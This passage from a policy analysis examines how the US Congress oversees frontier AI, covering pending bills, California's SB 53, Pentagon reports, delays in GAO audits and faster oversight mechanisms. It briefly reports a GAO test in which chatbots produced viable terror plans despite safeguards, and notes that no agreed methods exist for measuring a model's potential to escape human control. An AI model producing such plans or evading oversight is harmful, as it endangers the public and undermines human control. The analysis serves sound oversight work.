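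Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline in November and the text on December 2. The outline proposes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

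Of the three new bills, this one would give federal officials the most direct knowledge of the models, and so give Congress the most to check. An evaluator who spends years in one company's offices may start to see risks the way the company does. Congress could watch for this by asking how often evaluators found serious problems at each company, and whether they found fewer the longer they stayed.

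The Great American AI Act would strengthen CAISI the most. It would establish the center in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also create a voluntary federal program for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act left CAISI's legal status unchanged.

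Unless Congress passes these bills before its term ends on January 3, sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Audits may therefore begin before any statute sets standards for the auditors or gives Congress a right to the results.

### California's reports

California already has a law much like parts of the FRONTIER Act. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. It also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary every three months of the risks from using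 their models internally.

From 2027, California's law requires the office to send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymized, combined incident information. The FRONTIER Act's yearly report to Congress is almost the same, so it has the same weakness. However, California's law also lets the office send individual incident reports to the legislature after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A legislator who sees a worrying total can therefore ask for the individual reports behind it, and the office has clear authority to provide them.

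SB 53 also protects developers' employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of their reports. The July FRONTIER Act has no such protection, though it would let anyone confidentially report an incident to the under secretary. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public. An engineer's report about something her employer had hidden might therefore get less attention than the employer's own reports.

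If the first California reports contain only two or three totals, Congress will know to ask for more.

The July FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in incident reporting, transparency and outside audits of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois among the clause's targets, so the bill might have ended their requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would block state laws on model development for three years, and that a document from Trahan's office described the three states' safety laws as "federalized."

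A single national rule would spare companies from sending similar reports to several governments. But if the Commerce Department neglected its reports, no state could require reports of its own. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state legislature could still learn about incidents that Congress had not heard about.

### Duties already in force

Congress already gets some reports on dangerous uses of AI, mostly from the Pentagon. The FRONTIER Act would not replace those reports, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities.

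The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive sets out when senior officials must review such a weapon before the military develops or uses it. The act for 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

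These duties tell Congress what officials have allowed, which the FRONTIER Act's notices would miss. They also depend heavily on the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. If a frontier model recommends a target and an officer approves it within seconds, the system falls outside the definition and may not appear in the report. The reports are also exempt from online publication because they go to the defense committees.

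The act for 2026 added what Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* called "some very limited guardrails." For example, intelligence agencies must track and evaluate how AI performs. The act also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than today's and to report its findings to the defense committees by January 31, 2027. The report is due about two weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's deadline, so Congress could compare the Pentagon's view of the risks with the White House's plan.

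## Whether reports and audits can keep pace with AI

By the time the Pentagon's report on advanced AI reaches the defense committees in January, companies will probably have replaced some of the models its writers had in mind. Every report to Congress is somewhat out of date when it arrives, and how much depends mostly on how often it is due and how long officials take to write and approve it.

### How old the news is

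Suppose CAISI makes a serious finding on a random day and reports to Congress once a year. The finding waits six months on average for the reporting year to end, and then officials have to draft and clear the report. The average age of a finding when Congress reads it is therefore:

*half the reporting period + the time for drafting and clearance*

The NRC published its latest annual report on abnormal occurrences a little over eight months after the end of the year it covered. By then, an event from the middle of that year was about 14 months old, and one from the first week was about 20 months old.

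These delays can be compared with how quickly the lead in AI changes. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks.

| Channel | Average wait | Drafting and clearance | Average age | Changes of leader in that time |
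|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 6 months | 8 months, as at the NRC | 14 months | 8 or 9 |
| Six-monthly report | 3 months | 2 months, if officials hurry | 5 months | 3 |
| Three-day notification | None | 3 days | 3 days | Usually none |
| GAO audit of the shelved memo | 6 months before a team starts | 13 months | 19 months | 11 or 12 |

The three-day figure understates how long Congress could wait to learn of a danger, because the three days start with the Commerce Secretary's order under the FRONTIER Act. If the secretary issued that order two months after the memo about the water utilities, Congress would learn of the danger two months and three days after the memo.

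Clearing reports faster can do more to keep Congress's information current than requesting them more often. If clearance takes eight months, switching from annual to six-monthly reports lowers the average age of the information in the latest available report from 14 months to 11. Keeping reports annual but clearing them in two months lowers it to eight.

AI may speed up the drafting. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary, said AI could draft a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. But a faster first draft would not have shortened the review of the abnormal occurrence report, which sixteen NRC officials took more than two months to sign off on.

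Congress has already tried to shorten one kind of clearance. It was worried that the Pentagon took too long to comment on GAO's drafts and check them for secrets, so it told GAO to report on the delays every six months for two years. GAO's *Third Semiannual Report Examining Delays* found that the Pentagon took 36 days on average to comment on 85 drafts, although GAO generally allows 30, and that one set of comments took 145 days. The last of the four reports concluded that the Pentagon had become significantly slower since the series began. The reports did not reduce the delays, probably because the Pentagon faced no consequences for being late.

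### Two audits on the calendar

In July 2024, a Senate committee ordered GAO to audit responsible AI at the Pentagon. GAO published the audit 27 months later, on October 14, 2026. When the committee gave the order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Epoch AI's capabilities index with a score of 130. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162. That 32-point gain is about eight times the gain between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the committee's order.

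The Pentagon also changed while GAO was studying it. In August 2025 it placed its chief AI office under an undersecretary instead of directly under the deputy secretary. GAO had surveyed parts of the department that summer, so some of the answers it collected were more than a year old when Congress read them.

The covert test of AI platforms was much quicker. GAO ran it in spring 2026, dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18, according to its website. The month between those dates was probably the delay that a requester can ask for, so Senator Hassan may have received the results about six months after the test, and the public about a month later.

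Even seven months was long enough for all four companies to release newer models. Each told GAO that its products had improved since the test (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). Anthropic released two more models nine days before the report came out (Deutscher, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, 2026).

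The best score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or about eight points in seven months. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026. But an overall score can mislead because abilities improve at different rates. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score but trailed an Anthropic model at software engineering. A seven-month-old test of hacking could therefore be more or less out of date than the index suggests.

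### Findings that age and findings that last

AI models gain abilities quickly, so a finding that a model can do something dangerous stays accurate longer than a finding that no model can. If CAISI shows in March that one model can take over a water utility's software, other companies' models will probably be able to do it within months. For example, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on the index in July 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had in March. But a finding that no model can take over the software might be wrong by the next release.

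Committees should therefore treat a reassuring test result as temporary. CAISI could help by giving each result an expiry date, after which it would have to repeat the test or say that it no longer knows whether the result holds.

Test results for safeguards can go out of date because a company may block the trick that worked in April, or somebody may find a new one that defeats safeguards that held. The underlying weakness can remain after a particular failure is fixed. Kevin Walsh of GAO said in an agency video that working out the motive behind a user's question is "currently beyond this technology," FedScoop reported. If Walsh is right, some version of the weakness will survive several generations of models. Repeating the test would show whether it has.

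Findings about agencies usually stay valid much longer than findings about what AI can do. GAO studied the Pentagon's AI workforce from January 2022 to December 2023, according to DefenseScoop. ChatGPT came out ten months into the audit, but GAO's main finding, that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, hardly depended on what AI could do. GAO still lists its first recommendation as open. In August 2024 the department wrote a plan to carry it out, and by then a faster audit would have helped little.

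The same is true of whether an agency has a procedure for handling a dangerous result, or the legal power to act on one. These can change suddenly but usually don't, with reorganizations the main exception. If an audit criticizes an office and the secretary then abolishes it, the department can call the finding obsolete even though nobody has taken over the neglected work. GAO could make this harder by addressing its recommendations to whoever does the testing rather than to a named office.

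### Are audits too slow?

Critics say that audits are too slow for AI, and they are right about audits of models. Committees should not rely on a GAO report to learn what the newest model can do.

Critics who say audits are too slow for AI are mostly wrong about audits of agencies. In the invented case, GAO's report on the shelved memo would arrive 19 months after the test and 17 months after the developer released the model, too late to affect that release. But if nobody at CAISI had the job of warning the water utilities at the time of the test, probably nobody would have it when the report arrived, and that would matter for each of the dozen or so models that had taken the lead since.

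An accurate audit can still come after the disaster. Finding a missing procedure after 19 months prevents most of the harm if it would otherwise have stayed missing for ten years. But if the greatest danger comes in the next two years, 19 months uses up most of the time in which the audit could have helped, and the agency would still need time to add the procedure.

However, much of the delay in the invented case comes from waiting for something to go wrong. The senator requested the audit only after the developer had released the model. Auditors could have checked the year before whether CAISI had a rule about warning companies. Congress could order such an audit now, without knowing which model will cause trouble. It could also ask for preliminary findings before the report is ready.

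GAO might also get faster. Under its AI strategy, GAO aims to speed up its work with AI, but people must review any AI-generated material before using it in an audit. In the invented case, halving the eight months of fieldwork would bring the report out after about 15 months, but AI would not shorten the 30 days the department has to comment.

### Who can judge a test

Speed also depends on whether anyone working for Congress understands the subject. Congress once had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972. It had more than a hundred scientists, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, and cost about $22 million a year in its last years. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose its studies. In 1983, for example, it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees.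 Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the same year the House cut its committee staff by about a third. Supporters of the closure thought other bodies could do the work more cheaply. They also complained that the office's studies, which often took a year or more, arrived after Congress had made up its mind. Reviving the office would give Congress more expertise but not, by itself, faster answers.

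GAO took over much of this role and set up a science and technology team in 2019. By early 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). It also gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 alone. The consultations are probably the most useful of these for AI. A senator who has just heard that a model solved four of 100 hacking tasks needs someone to explain within the week whether that is alarming, but can wait longer for a full assessment.

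Dodaro (2025) told senators that demand for GAO's science and technology work was growing. GAO had tripled its capacity in the field since 2019, as MeriTalk reported, but the agency as a whole is shrinking. Its 2027 budget request would pay for the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to GAO. Hiring new experts would also be slow. GAO's inspector general found that filling jobs in three fields, including information technology, took 103 days on average in fiscal year 2024, as GAO reported, a period in which the lead in AI typically changes twice.

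Committee staff can move faster than auditors. An aide can call CAISI the day a model comes out, and a cleared aide can ask to see the test logs. But few aides have tested a frontier model, and AI companies can pay people with that experience far more than Congress does.

Even an expert auditor needs a standard for judging a test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines a plan for federal AI law that OpenAI published in June. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring how far a model could escape human control or speed up AI research. Even tests of cyber and biological abilities lack agreed methods. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop some of these methods with the companies. GAO might then have to judge CAISI by standards that the companies CAISI tests helped write.

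Standards that name particular benchmarks would soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the group added nine benchmarks to its collection in June and another 13 by July 8. Standards for how to run a test would last longer. Auditors could ask whether CAISI wrote its scoring rules in advance, tested the model with its safeguards off, repeated surprising results and kept the logs. A careful team could pass all these checks and still use tasks that are too easy or too hard, so GAO would need outside specialists to review the tasks, but it could start before the whole field agrees.

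### Reasons not to look

Congress usually investigates an administration harder when the other party holds the majority. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so officials can expect tougher questions about AI testing. But an opposition party has more reason to look for a scandal than for a missing procedure, and the president's party has a reason to dismiss whatever the opposition finds.

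Party control can also change during an audit. Democrats controlled the Senate when its committee ordered the Pentagon review in 2024, and Republicans controlled it when GAO delivered the report. Democrats will control it again when the committee considers the recommendations next year. An audit that Congress orders can survive such changes, whereas a senator who requests one by letter may lose interest or be voted out before it is finished.

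Companies have some control over how quickly Congress learns about their models. Khan notes that the government lacks the access, methods and specialists it needs to evaluate frontier models on its own. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to test a model before its release, but the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. A company might therefore benefit from answering CAISI's questions slowly. Congress could remove this incentive by pausing the deadline while CAISI waits for a company's reply.

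Companies also benefit from saying that a bad test result concerns an old model. The claim is often true, and members of Congress who don't want to regulate may be glad to accept it. But if it always ends the discussion, no test will ever count against a company.

The formula for a report's age holds only if somebody reads the report when it arrives. Congress receives thousands of reports a year, and if AI makes them easier to write, agencies may send longer ones. The Federal Reserve's reports on interest rates and the economy get more attention than most because the law requires its chair to testify to a committee in each chamber twice a year. Members may not read every page, but their staff have to look through the report for questions to ask. Requiring CAISI's director to testify about each of its reports would take a few days of the director's time.

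### Faster ways to check

Congress has sometimes arranged much quicker oversight, mostly when it was spending huge sums in a crisis.

| Precedent | What it cost | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| GAO reports on the 2008 bank rescue, at least every 60 days | The Treasury reimbursed GAO | A first report after 60 days, and better data on bank lending |
| GAO reports on the 2020 pandemic law, every two months at first | $20 million, with $77 million more in 2021 | An early warning about payments to dead people |
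| A special inspector general for the bank rescue | $50 million to start with | More than $11 billion in recoveries |
| Office space for GAO's auditors inside the Treasury, from 2008 | Part of the bank rescue work | Auditors close to the staff and records they were checking |
| Federal Reserve notices of emergency lending, within seven days | Some staff time | The reasons and terms of each program within about a week |
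| Cleared outside experts for the Senate Intelligence Committee, from 1997 | Little, because they volunteered | A warning that the NSA was falling behind new communications technology |

The bank rescue is the best evidence that GAO can work quickly. Congress approved up to $700 billion for it in October 2008, and on December 2 GAO published its first report, which found that the Treasury had no systematic way to check how banks were using the money. Early the next year the Treasury began to publish monthly data on lending by the largest recipients. GAO could find this gap within two months because it only had to ask how the Treasury would know whether banks were lending wisely, without judging the lending itself.

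In June 2020, GAO reported that the government had sent nearly $1.4 billion in pandemic payments to dead people, a figure that was then eight weeks old. GAO suggested that Congress give the Treasury full access to federal death records. Congress passed a law to do this in December 2020 but wrote a three-year delay into it, so the access began only in December 2023.

These reviews had advantages that an audit of CAISI would lack. Payments leave records that auditors already know how to check, and Congress had given GAO money and firm deadlines. The first pandemic report was about 400 pages long, and probably few members read it. GAO switched to quarterly reports in 2021.

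Congress could afford a short quarterly report on CAISI. GAO spends about $260,000 a year per full-time employee, so a standing team of eight would cost about $2.1 million. That is little for Congress but equal to a fifth of CAISI's budget, and answering the team's questions would take the center's few staff away from testing models. The auditors should therefore work mostly from CAISI's files and hold few interviews.

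A special inspector general could investigate crimes and follow a warning from one agency to another. The one for the bank rescue recovered far more than it cost, although prosecutors deserve part of the credit. Ordinary inspectors general also report good returns, and the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reports $8 for every dollar it spent in the year to September 2025. These figures are of little use for judging AI safety oversight, which aims to prevent harm and may have no money to recover.

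A law creating such an office has to define its jurisdiction carefully. Congress created another special inspector general for the pandemic in 2020, with $25 million. The Treasury disputed how many of its programs the office could investigate, and in 2021 the Justice Department's lawyers sided with the Treasury. A law creating a special inspector general for AI would need to name CAISI, the NSA's testing work and the White House task force, or officials could claim that any of them was outside the office's jurisdiction. The office would also start slowly, since both of these offices waited about two months for the Senate to confirm a head, who could build a staff only after that.

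Auditors based at CAISI would notice things that never reach a report, such as a tester's complaint that nobody had answered a memo. They might also grow too friendly with the staff, or miss what the staff hid. Banking regulators had about 65 examiners based at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost some $6 billion on trades it had not fully explained to them. Those examiners were overseeing a company, but auditors in an agency could have the same trouble. GAO could rotate its auditors every year or two, though each replacement would need time to learn the work.

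Volunteers are a cheaper source of expertise. In the late 1990s, the Senate Intelligence Committee had volunteers with the clearances to study the NSA's problems in detail, and it used their advice to press for modernization. A similar group could examine a few of CAISI's classified tests each year. It would be hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no financial interest in them. Recently retired researchers may still own shares in their former employers, so the committee would have to publish the volunteers' financial interests and keep them away from tests of those companies' models.

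Notices triggered by an event are the fastest tool, but Congress has to define the event well. The Federal Reserve's duty to report emergency loans is clear because it is easy to tell when it has authorized one. But Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

For AI, inaction could trigger a report to Congress. CAISI's tracking system would automatically notify the committee if, 14 days after CAISI's testers recorded a serious finding, nobody had entered either the date of a warning or a reason for waiting. The shelved memo would have reached Congress in March without anyone having to decide it was worth reporting. A director could still get around the system by persuading the testers not to record a finding, so an auditor would have to compare the system's entries with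 the test logs periodically.
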